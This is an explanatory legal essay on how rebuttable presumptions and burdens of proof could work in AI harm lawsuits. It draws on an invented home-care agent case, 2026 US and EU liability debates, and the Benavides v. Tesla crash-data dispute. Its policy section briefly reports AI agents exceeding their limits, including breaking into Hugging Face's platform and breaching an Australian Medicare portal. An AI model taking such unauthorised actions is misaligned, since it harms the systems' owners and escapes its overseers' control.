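# Rebuttable presumptions and the burden of proof in AI harm cases

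## What a presumption does, and why shared control makes proof hard

A rebuttable presumption is a rule of evidence under which a court treats one fact as true once a party has proved another, unless the opponent offers evidence against the presumed fact. Courts have long used such rules where direct proof is scarce or where one side has most of it. For example, courts presume that a properly addressed, stamped and posted letter was received, and that a person missing for many years without word is dead. These rules differ from conclusive presumptions, which no evidence can displace.

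Rebuttable presumptions are a natural tool to try in AI harm cases, because the injured person often knows little more than that something went wrong. Proof is hardest when an AI system and a human shared control. In an ordinary civil case, the injured person then has to show which of them caused the harm.

### What a claimant has to prove

Two kinds of civil claim matter most here. In negligence, the claimant must prove fault, causation and damage. Fault means the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care and did not meet it. Causation usually means the harm would not have happened but for that failure. A nurse who misreads a chart has been careless, but does not owe damages for a stroke the patient would have had anyway.

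In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove a defect instead of fault. This means showing that the product was less safe than the law requires because the particular unit was made incorrectly, the whole design was unsafe, or the warnings were inadequate. The claimant must still prove causation and damage. In principle this is easier than proving fault, since a careful manufacturer can still be liable for a defective product. But a claimant who challenges a design often has to show that a safer one was feasible, and the company that built an AI model holds most of the evidence on that point. American courts have also differed over whether software counts as a product.

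In both kinds of claim, common-law courts ask whether each element is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50 percent. Many continental European courts set a higher standard and require the judge to be convinced, so missing evidence can weaken a claim even more there.

### Two burdens and a posted letter

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties, and most confusion about presumptions comes from mixing them up. The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence on a point for a reasonable factfinder (the jury, or the judge where there is no jury) to decide it in one's favour. A party who fails to do this loses the point without a jury decision. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the factfinder, so whoever bears it loses if the factfinder is undecided. A claimant normally starts the case with both burdens.

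Suppose a landlord must prove that a tenant received a notice, but nobody saw it arrive. The landlord can prove that the letter was mailed with the right address and a stamp. This is the *basic fact*, which a claimant must prove to trigger a presumption. The court must then assume the *presumed fact*, that the letter arrived, unless the tenant rebuts it. The tenant might testify that no letter came, or bring a record of a fire at the sorting office. This is *rebuttal evidence*, offered to show that the presumed fact is false.

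How much the landlord gains from proving the posting depends on which rule the court applies.

- Under a *permissive inference*, the jury may conclude from the posting that the letter arrived, but nothing obliges it to. Strictly speaking this is not a presumption, though judges and statutes sometimes use the word for it.
- A *bursting-bubble presumption* shifts only the burden of production. If the tenant offers no evidence, the court takes the letter as received; once the tenant produces enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it never came, the presumption disappears and the landlord must persuade the jury in the ordinary way.
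- A *burden-shifting presumption* also moves the burden of persuasion on the presumed fact to the opponent. The tenant must now convince the jury that the letter never came.

The difference between the two presumptions matters when the jury cannot decide. Suppose the tenant seems honest, the post is usually reliable, and the jurors think it equally likely that the letter did or did not arrive. On the same evidence, the landlord loses under a bursting-bubble presumption and wins under a burden-shifting one. This may not happen very often with letters, but it could happen a good deal with an AI system whose record is incomplete.

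### The home-care case

The following case is invented, and will serve as the running example. A home-care company uses an AI agent, a software system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to manage medication for people who live at home. One afternoon the record shows this:

- **14:02:10** The agent changes a patient's medication delivery.
- **14:02:41** The agent passes the change to a coordinator.
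- **14:02:49** The coordinator approves it.

The patient suffers an injury. Part of the log is missing, a *log* being a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, actions, warnings and approvals.

There are three possible defendants. The *developer* is the company that trained the model or built the AI product. The home-care company is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. The coordinator is the *human operator*, the person who supervises, instructs or takes over from the system.

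The *handoff* is the moment at which control passes between the AI system and the human operator. It appears to have happened at 14:02:41, but the three surviving times fit two different accounts. In one, the change took effect at 14:02:10, and the coordinator was notified when it was already running and approved it 39 seconds after it began, too late to matter. In the other, the change waited for approval, and the coordinator was the last person who could have stopped it. The missing part of the log may contain the entry that would show which account is correct. It may also contain the screen that the coordinator saw in the eight seconds before approving the change, which could have shown a prominent warning or only a button.

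Each defendant can therefore argue that the fault lies elsewhere. The developer can argue that the model behaved as designed, that the home-care company gave it an outdated medication list or set the wrong limits, and that a person approved the result. The company can argue that it had no way to inspect the workings of the product it bought. The coordinator can argue that the agent presented the change as routine and gave no reason to doubt it. All of these arguments are plausible.

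An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the patient's claim. Suppose the jury hears all the available evidence and rules out the patient's illness as the cause. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a defect in the agent caused the injury, a 35 percent chance that the company's faulty set-up did, and a 25 percent chance that the coordinator's careless approval did. Assume for simplicity that only one of these was the cause. The jury is then certain that one of the three defendants is responsible, but the chance is below 50 percent for each of them. If the jury considers each defendant separately, the patient loses all three claims.

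Real cases are more complicated than this, sometimes in ways that help the patient. A bad change and a hurried approval may both have been necessary for the injury, in which case the developer and the coordinator may both be liable, but the patient would have to prove this from the same inadequate record. An employer is also generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. If the coordinator is the company's employee, a court willing to add the two probabilities would find a 60 percent chance that the company is responsible, and the patient would win. If the coordinator comes from an outside staffing agency, the court may well refuse to add them, and the outcome would then depend on a contract the patient has never seen.

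The patient hasn't seen anything else that bears on those 39 seconds either. The home-care company has its settings, its staff instructions and whatever remains of the log. The developer has the *model internals*, meaning the weights (the numerical values that training produced), the activations and the training records that bear on why a model acted as it did. The coordinator has only a memory of eight seconds at work. A court can order the other side to hand over documents, but only those that still exist.

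A presumption changes who suffers from this gap. A legislature could require the court to assume that a defect in the agent caused the injury once the patient proves that the agent made the change and that a change of this kind can produce this injury. The developer would then need evidence to rebut that assumption. A presumption could also be a bad rule. If the court presumed from the approval at 14:02:49 that the coordinator caused the harm, the burden would fall on the one defendant who may have no records to rebut it.

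### Why the question is live in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a check on AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when creators are liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In a television interview that month, he said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents being tested broke into a platform for sharing AI models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has likewise argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

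On October 9 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. In November the White House's AI task force was more lenient toward companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that it advised federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith. That advice covers action by regulators, not private claims for damages like the home-care patient's.

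A policy that relies on lawsuits works only if claimants can win them, and the law here is unsettled. Eastland notes that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent, and that both the developer and the deployer shape how a model behaves. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

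Much of this worry concerns hacking, and not all of it applies to the home-care case. The main American computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that there is no clear responsible party when AI systems act by themselves. Negligence requires only a lack of care, not intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, drew roughly this distinction at a Senate hearing on September 30, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said the need to prove intent could limit criminal law, while state tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) is flexible enough to apply to new situations. Ohm seems right about the flexibility, but a flexible standard of care does not help a jury establish what happened between 14:02:10 and 14:02:49. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt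 strict liability for developers, which would remove the need to prove fault, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would make developers liable on various terms.

Reporting duties do not fill this gap either. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its intended limits. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and no breakout had clearly met it by the end of November. Companies have been slow to report voluntarily. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. If a national government can wait a month to learn of a breach, a home-care patient may never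 learn that an agent was involved with the medication.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that contained rebuttable presumptions for cases of this sort. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on October 22, 2026, in a parliamentary debate on global AI governance. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports his explanation that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments in the Council were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Síkela added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

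The Parliament split mostly by party. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and that the Greens also wanted liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said much the same about the AI Act and autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the week before. Axel Voss, a German conservative, was an exception to the party split, as he included liability requirements in a proposal for international inspections of AI.

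On compensation alone, the critics have the stronger argument, because a fine on the developer would not pay the home-care patient anything. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a violation without compensating the victim, and that the withdrawal left the difficulties of proving fault and causation unresolved.

The critics' comparison of AI to a phone charger is weaker. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a charger exploded in somebody's house, everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison works when an AI system causes harm with nobody else involved, but not when a coordinator approved the system's action eight seconds after it asked. A rule written only for cases like the charger's would leave a court to guess how much weight to give that approval.

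## How the two kinds of presumption work at trial

A bursting-bubble presumption and a burden-shifting presumption help the claimant equally until the opponent produces evidence, and even after that they usually lead to the same verdict. Their effects differ when the opponent's evidence is legally sufficient to rebut the presumption but does not persuade the factfinder.

Suppose the patient in the home-care case sues only the developer, in product liability, before a jury. Suppose also that a statute supplies the presumption sketched earlier. If the agent made the medication change and such a change can produce this injury, the court must assume that a defect in the agent caused the injury. The presumed fact covers two elements of the claim, defect and causation, though a legislature could presume only one of them.

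### The patient's case and the developer's motion

The patient goes first and offers the surviving log entry for 14:02:10. A doctor then testifies that this kind of change can cause this kind of injury.

The developer may dispute these basic facts. For example, it could argue that the coordinator ordered the change and the agent only carried it out. The jury would then decide who made the change, and the presumption would apply only if it found that the agent did.

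Once the patient has presented all this evidence, the developer will probably ask the judge to end the case, arguing that no reasonable jury could find a defect. Without a presumption, the motion might well succeed, because an agent with no defect would have left the same log entry if the home-care company had given it an outdated medication list. With either kind of presumption, the motion fails because proof of the basic facts substitutes for evidence of a defect.

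### Three possible defences

Suppose the developer offers no evidence. Its lawyer reminds the jury that coordinators make mistakes, but a lawyer's argument is not evidence. Under either rule, the patient wins on defect and causation. If nobody disputes the basic facts, the judge decides both issues without the jury, which is called a directed verdict. If the developer disputes the basic facts, the judge tells the jurors that if they find those facts to be true, they must find for the patient on defect and causation. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Universal Insurance Company of North America v. Michael Warfel* (2012), a case about sinkhole insurance, confirms that the two schools of thought agree on this result. The patient still has to prove how much the injury cost.

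Now suppose the developer calls one of its engineers. The engineer ran the model on 200 sample patient charts without seeing an error of this kind, and thinks an outdated medication list is the more likely explanation. Under cross-examination, the engineer admits that the tests used a slightly later version of the model and that nobody has found the list the agent was using. A reasonable juror could accept this testimony or reject it.

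The engineer's testimony is enough to make a bursting-bubble presumption disappear, whether or not the judge believes it. Under a burden-shifting presumption, the testimony only keeps the developer from losing automatically.

If the jurors find the engineer convincing, the developer wins under both rules. If they reject the testimony and think the other evidence points to a defect, the patient wins under both. But if they cannot decide, the side with the burden of persuasion loses, as in the example of the posted letter. That side is the patient under the bursting-bubble rule and the developer under the burden-shifting rule.

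The two rules can also lead to different results before the jury decides the case. Once the presumption has burst, the patient's remaining evidence is a log entry and a doctor's opinion. The judge may rule that no reasonable jury could find a defect on that evidence, and end the case. The patient then loses because of the engineer's testimony, which the jury might not have believed. Under a burden-shifting presumption, the jury would have heard the engineer, and the patient would have won if the jury had disbelieved the testimony.

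Finally, suppose the home-care company finds a backup copy of the medication list that includes a drug the patient had stopped taking. The engineer runs the exact version of the model on that list and gets the same change. With the drug removed from the list, the model does not change the delivery. An independent pharmacist confirms that the change was right for the patient the list described. If the jury accepts this evidence, the developer wins under both rules.

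Even here the rules could lead to different outcomes. The patient might reply that a safe agent would have checked whether the list was current. If the jurors then found the evidence of a design defect evenly balanced, the burden of persuasion would again decide the case.

### How much evidence bursts the bubble

Rebuttal evidence is usually sufficient if a reasonable jury could find from it that the presumed fact is false. The judge does not decide whether the evidence is true. The federal rule on presumptions does not specify a standard, and the treatise section *Federal Rule 301* traces this test to the case law. Some courts have used other tests, which range from requiring only a scrap of evidence to requiring enough to make the presumed fact as likely false as true.

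A party's own sworn statement can be enough to rebut a presumption. In *In re Yoder* (1985), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed an earlier case in which a claimant and her lawyer had sworn that they never received a government notice. The court had said that those statements would have rebutted a presumption of mailing. Judge Fuentes of the Third Circuit reached a similar result in the case of Karen Cappuccio, a borrower whose signature appeared on a notice of her right to cancel a mortgage. The trial judge had told the jury that Cappuccio needed more than her own testimony to rebut the presumption that she received the notice. Fuentes found no basis for that requirement in the lending statute or the Federal Rules of Evidence.

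These cases suggest that a developer could end the presumption with testimony from a single employee. But a borrower knows firsthand whether she received a document, while an engineer who has never seen the missing part of the log doesn't know firsthand why the model acted at 14:02:10. A bare assertion that the model worked as designed should probably not be enough. Tests on the right version of the model probably would be enough, even if the jury might find them unconvincing.

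A legislature can require more to rebut a presumption. *Presumptions* (1944), a survey in the *Canadian Bar Review*, describes a test from many Washington State decisions that required evidence from at least one disinterested witness. In an AI case, such a rule would stop a developer from rebutting the presumption with only its own engineers' testimony, and might push it to let an outside expert examine the model.

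Smaller differences in wording may matter less. Under section 604 of the California Evidence Code, a presumption of this kind lasts until someone introduces evidence that "would support a finding" that the presumed fact is false. *Classification of rebuttable presumptions* (2025), section 90.302 of the Florida Statutes, requires "credible evidence sufficient to sustain a finding". The word "credible" might let a Florida judge disregard testimony that nobody could believe, but the rest of the phrase is the ordinary test. A drafter who wants a stricter test should state it explicitly.

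### What the jury may still infer

After the presumption disappears, the jury can still consider the log entry and the doctor's testimony for whatever they are worth. Under the drafting committee's comment on the Minnesota Rules of Evidence's *Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, a judge may still tell the jury about a permissive inference if the underlying facts are strong enough, but should never put it in terms of a presumption. California's section 604 and Florida's section 90.301, *Presumption defined; inferences* (Florida Statutes, 2025), also preserve any appropriate inference.

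The value of the inference depends on the link between the basic fact and the presumed fact. In 1922, Professor Zechariah Chafee described presumptions that rest partly on experience as having "a logical core." The presumption that a posted letter arrived has one because most letters do arrive, so a jury that hears the tenant deny receiving the notice can still reasonably find that it came. Some other presumptions have almost no logical core. When two people die in the same accident and nobody knows who died first, the law may presume an order of death simply so that a court can divide their property. Once contrary evidence removes that presumption, the shared accident gives little or no basis for inferring the presumed order.

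The home-care presumption rests on a weaker inference than the letter presumption. A harmful change by the agent is some evidence of a defect, but an outdated list or a wrong limit set by the company could cause the same change. A judge could easily conclude that the basic facts do not support a finding of defect on their own. In that case, a bursting-bubble presumption would help the patient only if the developer produced no adequate evidence. A legislature could strengthen the inference by requiring the patient to prove a further fact that points to a defect, but that would make the presumption harder to trigger.

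### Thayer and Morgan

James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, gave the classic statement of the bursting-bubble rule in an 1898 treatise. In Thayer's account, a presumption settles which party has to produce evidence next. It is not itself evidence, so it has no further effect once the opponent has produced some. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, accepted this view and quoted a comparison of presumptions to bats, "flitting in the twilight but disappearing in the sunshine of actual facts".

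Thayer was less strict than many of his later followers. *Presumptions* points out that he wrote that no fixed rule determined how much evidence the opponent needed. The amount could range from just enough to call for a reply to enough to exclude all doubt. The idea that any sufficient evidence destroys any presumption comes in good part from the judges and lawyers who adopted his theory.

Edmund Morgan, also a Harvard professor, attacked the rule in a series of essays that began in 1931. In one of his examples, a truck is in a collision while someone other than its owner is driving. Some courts presume that the driver had the owner's permission. If the owner testifies that he gave no permission, the presumption disappears, even if the jury does not believe him. Morgan thought it absurd that worthless evidence could have this effect.

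Morgan built on Francis Bohlen's 1920 argument that courts create presumptions for particular reasons and should give each one an effect that fits its reason. For a presumption that exists only for procedural convenience, such as the one that a long-missing person is dead, Morgan thought it was enough to shift the burden of production, provided the jury believed the rebuttal evidence. He thought a presumption that serves a social purpose should shift the burden of persuasion as well.

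*Statutory and Common Law Presumptions in Montana* (Clarke, 1976) summarises a later list by Morgan of seven reasons for creating presumptions. The reason that fits AI harm especially well is to make the party with special access to the facts reveal them. The example is freight that arrives damaged after passing through several carriers. The buyer cannot tell which carrier damaged it, so the law presumes that the last one did. Morgan saw little objection to putting the burden of persuasion on that carrier, and did not think it should escape by offering testimony that the jury disbelieved.

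Thayer's account works best where the opponent's evidence is likely to settle the question once produced, as when a carrier has a signed receipt showing that the goods were already broken when it collected them. In the home-care case, the developer might produce everything it has and still leave the jury undecided, because part of the log no longer exists. Thayer's presumption would have brought out the available evidence, as he wanted, but would not help the jury decide. Morgan's rule would help, because he thought a presumption must at least be strong enough to settle a case in which the jury found both possibilities equally likely.

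By 1937, Morgan favoured a single statute under which every presumption would shift the burden of persuasion. Morgan then became the chief drafter of a model evidence code for the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Some members thought the Constitution prohibited shifting the burden when the basic fact had no value as evidence, so the draft shifted it only when the basic fact had some.

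*Presumptions* reports that when the Institute debated this at its 1941 meeting, the law professors mostly supported Morgan and the judges on the committee mostly supported Thayer. Judge Lummus of Massachusetts argued that even after the presumption was gone, a jury could still infer that a letter had arrived. He thought Morgan's rule was workable, but not good enough to justify making most states change their law. Professor Eldredge replied with the case of an addressee who denies receiving a letter and then loses credibility under cross-examination. Under Thayer's rule, the judge could not tell the jurors that they must find the letter arrived if they disbelieved the denial.

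Judge Augustus Hand worried that trial judges could not reliably tell which basic facts had value as evidence, and admitted to having been "converted, reconverted, unconverted, deceived, disillusioned" on the subject. His worry was a reasonable objection to the compromise in the draft, but not to a simple rule that always shifted the burden of persuasion, because that rule would not have required judges to make the distinction. The Institute's 1942 code adopted Thayer's rule.

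### How Congress rejected the burden-shifting draft

Morgan's view was nearly adopted about thirty years later. The advisory committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence proposed that every civil presumption should shift the burden of persuasion, unless a statute or another rule provided otherwise. In its notes, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, the committee explained that fairness, policy and probability determine who bears the burden of proof in the first place. Presumptions rest on the same considerations, so the committee thought a lesser effect would not satisfy them. It rejected the bursting-bubble rule as too "slight and evanescent".

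The committee also had to answer the constitutional objection. In 1929, the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia statute that presumed a railroad negligent when one of its trains injured someone, unless the railroad proved it had taken reasonable care. The case concerned a collision at a crossing, and the Court saw no rational connection between the mere fact of a collision and anyone's negligence. The Court had upheld a Mississippi presumption in 1910, but that one required a railroad only to produce some evidence after a derailment.

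The committee considered the constitutional question settled by a 1959 insurance case, in which the Supreme Court applied without hesitation a North Dakota rule that made an insurer prove that a death was suicide. On that reading, a burden-shifting presumption against an AI developer would not be unconstitutional merely because it moved the burden of persuasion in a civil case. It would still be wise to choose basic facts with some logical connection to a defect.

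The House Judiciary Committee thought the bursting-bubble rule too weak and the advisory committee's draft too strong. Its compromise shifted the burden of production and let the presumption survive contrary evidence. The jury would then treat the presumption itself as sufficient evidence of the presumed fact. The Senate committee objected that this would confuse jurors, who would have to weigh a legal rule as if it were testimony. It quoted the judiciary's rules committees: "Presumptions are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence." California repealed a similar rule in 1965, after what the Senate report described as 93 troublesome years.

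The Senate version shifted only the burden of production. A conference of the two houses adopted it, and Congress enacted Rule 301 in January 1975. A 2011 revision simplified the language but was not intended to change results. The wording in the U.S. Code's *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* had not changed as of February 2026.

Congress clearly rejected Morgan's rule, but it was less clear about adopting Thayer's. According to the conference report, a judge should tell the jury that it "may presume" the presumed fact if nobody has contradicted it, and that it "may infer" the fact if somebody has. Harvard Wiki's *Conflicting Presumptions*, a law teaching page, calls this passage "gibberish" and asks whether jurors would know the difference. The criticism is fair, because an unanswered presumption is mandatory under Thayer's rule and "may" makes it sound optional.

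*Federal Rule 301* reports that courts have read Rule 301 as essentially Thayer's rule. *Evidence Scholars Amicus Brief* (2016), filed in a securities case against the oil company Petrobras, argues that the rule lets courts shift the burden of persuasion where necessary. A drafter who wants that result would be unwise to rely on the brief's argument.

### What happens when a statute is silent

Understanding Evidence's *Key Points* (2018) explains that Rule 301 does not create presumptions and only governs the effect of those that come from elsewhere. Suppose Congress created a federal claim for harm by AI agents and provided that a court "shall presume" a defect, but did not specify the presumption's effect. Federal courts would apply the Rule 301 default, and the presumption would vanish once the developer produced sufficient evidence.

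Congress can give a presumption a stronger effect if it says so. The patent statute presumes that a patent is valid and puts the burden of proving otherwise on the challenger. In *Microsoft v. i4i*, the Supreme Court held that the challenger must also meet a higher standard than "more likely than not". Under a presumption with that effect, a developer could lose even after persuading a jury that the agent was probably sound.

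The home-care patient's claim arises under state law, so Rule 302 matters more. It provides that state law determines the effect of a presumption about a claim or defence governed by state law, even in federal court. The advisory committee limited this principle to presumptions about a substantive element, such as defect or causation. It left presumptions on lesser points, which it called "tactical", to federal law. A presumption that the developer received an emailed document might be tactical if receipt were not an element of the claim.

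State law can differ considerably. Minnesota's general rule follows the federal one, while Florida has both kinds of presumption and sorts them by purpose. Under section 90.303, in Florida Statutes' *Presumption affecting the burden of producing evidence defined* (2026), a presumption that exists primarily to help decide the particular case, rather than to carry out public policy, shifts only the burden of production unless a statute provides otherwise. Under section 90.304, in Florida Statutes' *Presumption affecting the burden of proof defined* (2026), all other rebuttable presumptions shift the burden of persuasion, called the "burden of proof" in the code.

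Florida has a presumption of the stronger kind for firefighters who develop tuberculosis, hypertension or heart disease. The state's courts gave it the stronger effect because the legislature had recognised the dangers of smoke, heat and toxic fumes. Firefighters, like people harmed by AI, may struggle to prove what caused their injuries.

In the sinkhole case, the Supreme Court of Florida held that section 90.303 applies unless the statute creating the presumption has express language to the contrary, refers to a different approach or is clearly meant to advance a particular social policy. That is nearly the opposite of a literal reading of section 90.304, which seems to make burden-shifting the default because it covers everything that section 90.303 leaves out. The statute in the case required insurers to obtain expert reports on suspected sinkhole damage and said the findings "shall be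 presumed correct". Michael Warfel's insurer relied on such a report to refuse his claim, and the trial judge told the jury that Warfel had to prove the report wrong. Warfel lost, but an appeals court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court agreed that the instruction was wrong.

The insurer had argued that the presumption would serve social policy by reducing disputes and costs. The court doubted that these were social policies. A legislature that justified an AI presumption only as a way to make litigation cheaper could face the same objection. It is safer to cite section 90.304 in the text of the presumption, as Florida's paternity statutes do. Florida's statute on undue influence over wills also names the policy it serves.

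Drafters should also make clear that the presumption applies in court. The Florida judges' first reason for ruling against the insurer was that the sinkhole presumption governed only the handling of insurance claims, not lawsuits. A statute that presumed an AI incident report to be correct could run into the same problem if it appeared among rules for reporting to a regulator.

Florida took its system from California, but the two tests are not identical. Under section 603 of the California Evidence Code, a presumption shifts only the burden of production if it serves no public policy other than helping to decide the particular case. Under section 605, a presumption that serves some other public policy affects the burden of proof, and section 606 (2019) places that burden on the opponent.

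The difference between the Florida and California rules could matter for an AI presumption with two purposes, such as getting the developer to produce its records and protecting patients. A Florida court would ask which purpose was primary. In California, protecting patients might be enough to shift the burden of persuasion. Section 605's examples of qualifying policies include the security of people who "entrust themselves or their property to the administration of others". That description seems to fit a home-care patient, although the drafters were probably thinking of trustees and guardians.

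A legislature can avoid these arguments by stating the presumption's effect in the statute. For a burden-shifting presumption, it could provide that "the developer must prove that it is more likely than not that no defect in the agent caused the injury". For a bursting-bubble presumption, it could provide that "the presumption ends when the developer produces evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that no defect in the agent caused the injury".

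## Who holds the logs and can show when control changed hands

A presumption pushes one party to produce evidence, which helps only if the evidence exists and that party can get it. In the home-care case, the evidence is probably spread across the developer's servers, the company's system and the coordinator's tablet.

The table describes the usual arrangement when a company runs an agent on a model it buys from a developer, though contracts can change most of it. A *tool call* is a command that the agent sends to another program, such as an instruction to change a delivery. The row on sensor data applies mainly to cars and medical devices such as infusion pumps.

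| Evidence | Who creates it | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who can read it | What it costs an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The deployer writes standing instructions; the human operator types requests | The deployer, for as long as it chooses; the developer, often for weeks or not at all | Anyone | Low: a document request, once a lawsuit has begun |
| Tool calls | The agent sends them; the deployer's software carries them out | The deployer, for as long as it chooses; the developer may briefly hold the command but not the result | An engineer who knows the deployer's system | Moderate: a request and some expert time |
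| Warnings | The developer's or deployer's software | Usually the deployer, which may keep the fact of a warning but not the screen | Anyone can read the text; only an expert can rebuild the screen | Moderate to high |
| Approvals | The human operator | The deployer, sometimes for years if they form part of a medical record | Anyone | Low |
| Sensor data | The car or device | The device, often briefly; the manufacturer, for as long as it chooses | Often only the manufacturer or a specialist | High: forensic copying and possibly a court fight |
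| Handoff times | Whichever program passes control | The deployer or manufacturer; a few laws set a minimum | An expert, if several clocks are involved | Moderate to high |

The costs are highest where only the manufacturer has the tools to read the data. A lawsuit over a Tesla crash in Florida is the best-documented example.

### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through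 a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and other sensor data into a single file and sent it to Tesla, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla calls such a file a snapshot and can use it to make a video of what the car detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui explain in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that this was standard practice.

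About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him but told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the unit holding the snapshot, an account Tesla withdrew after finding evidence that contradicted it. The police had the unit but depended on Tesla to read it.

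The Benavides family sued Tesla in April 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records Tesla's explanation of why its search failed. Tesla normally indexes a snapshot by an ID for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. It said it could find neither ID for McGee's car, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In May 2024, Tesla told the court it had already produced all the log data it had.

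That August, the plaintiffs obtained the control units from the Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because starting the unit could trigger a software update and destroy the data. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from the unit's contents. He opened a forensic copy and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

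The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the unit and that nothing had overwritten the file. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would not be able to extract the data from a car that crashed today, because Tesla has tightened its controls.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused in April 2025. She did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy any. She called its failure to find the file negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She also gave weight to the fact that, three months before trial, the plaintiffs had received everything they asked for. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. But a deletion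 is hard to reconcile with Tesla's having had the data all along, and would not by itself prove a motive.

State judge Michael Robinson sanctioned Tesla in a separate suit over a 2021 crash near Coral Gables that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025). The dispute there was about Tesla's late production of reports on tests of the car's underside. Some reports wrongly attribute that order to the trial judge in this case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, for example, states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations after the crash data was recovered.

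A drafter can therefore cite *Benavides* as evidence that a company can fail for more than a year to find a crucial file on its own servers, despite its technical advantages, but should not cite it as a proven cover-up.

### What the recovered data settled

Both sides used the snapshot at trial. In the video the plaintiffs made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour a car covers roughly 91 feet per second, so the first detection came less than two seconds before the crash. The plaintiffs argued that separate radar data put the first detection at more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds. McGee acknowledged that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds.

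Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, told the jury that the data proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. Brett Schreiber, for the plaintiffs, stressed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The video also showed the car planning a path through the parked vehicle. Both lawyers could be right, because Smith was describing what a careful driver would have done and Schreiber what a safe car would have done. The jury could not determine from the logs how to divide the blame between McGee and Tesla.

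The parties agreed that Autopilot was still partly on as the car approached the intersection, because McGee had pressed the accelerator only lightly. Even with the data, they disagreed about whether pressing it had switched off automatic emergency braking.

Records from earlier drives mattered too. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot imposes on drivers who ignore its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla argued that this showed he was a reckless driver, while the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had recorded the misuse and done little to stop it. A claimant who asks only for the log of the accident could miss such evidence.

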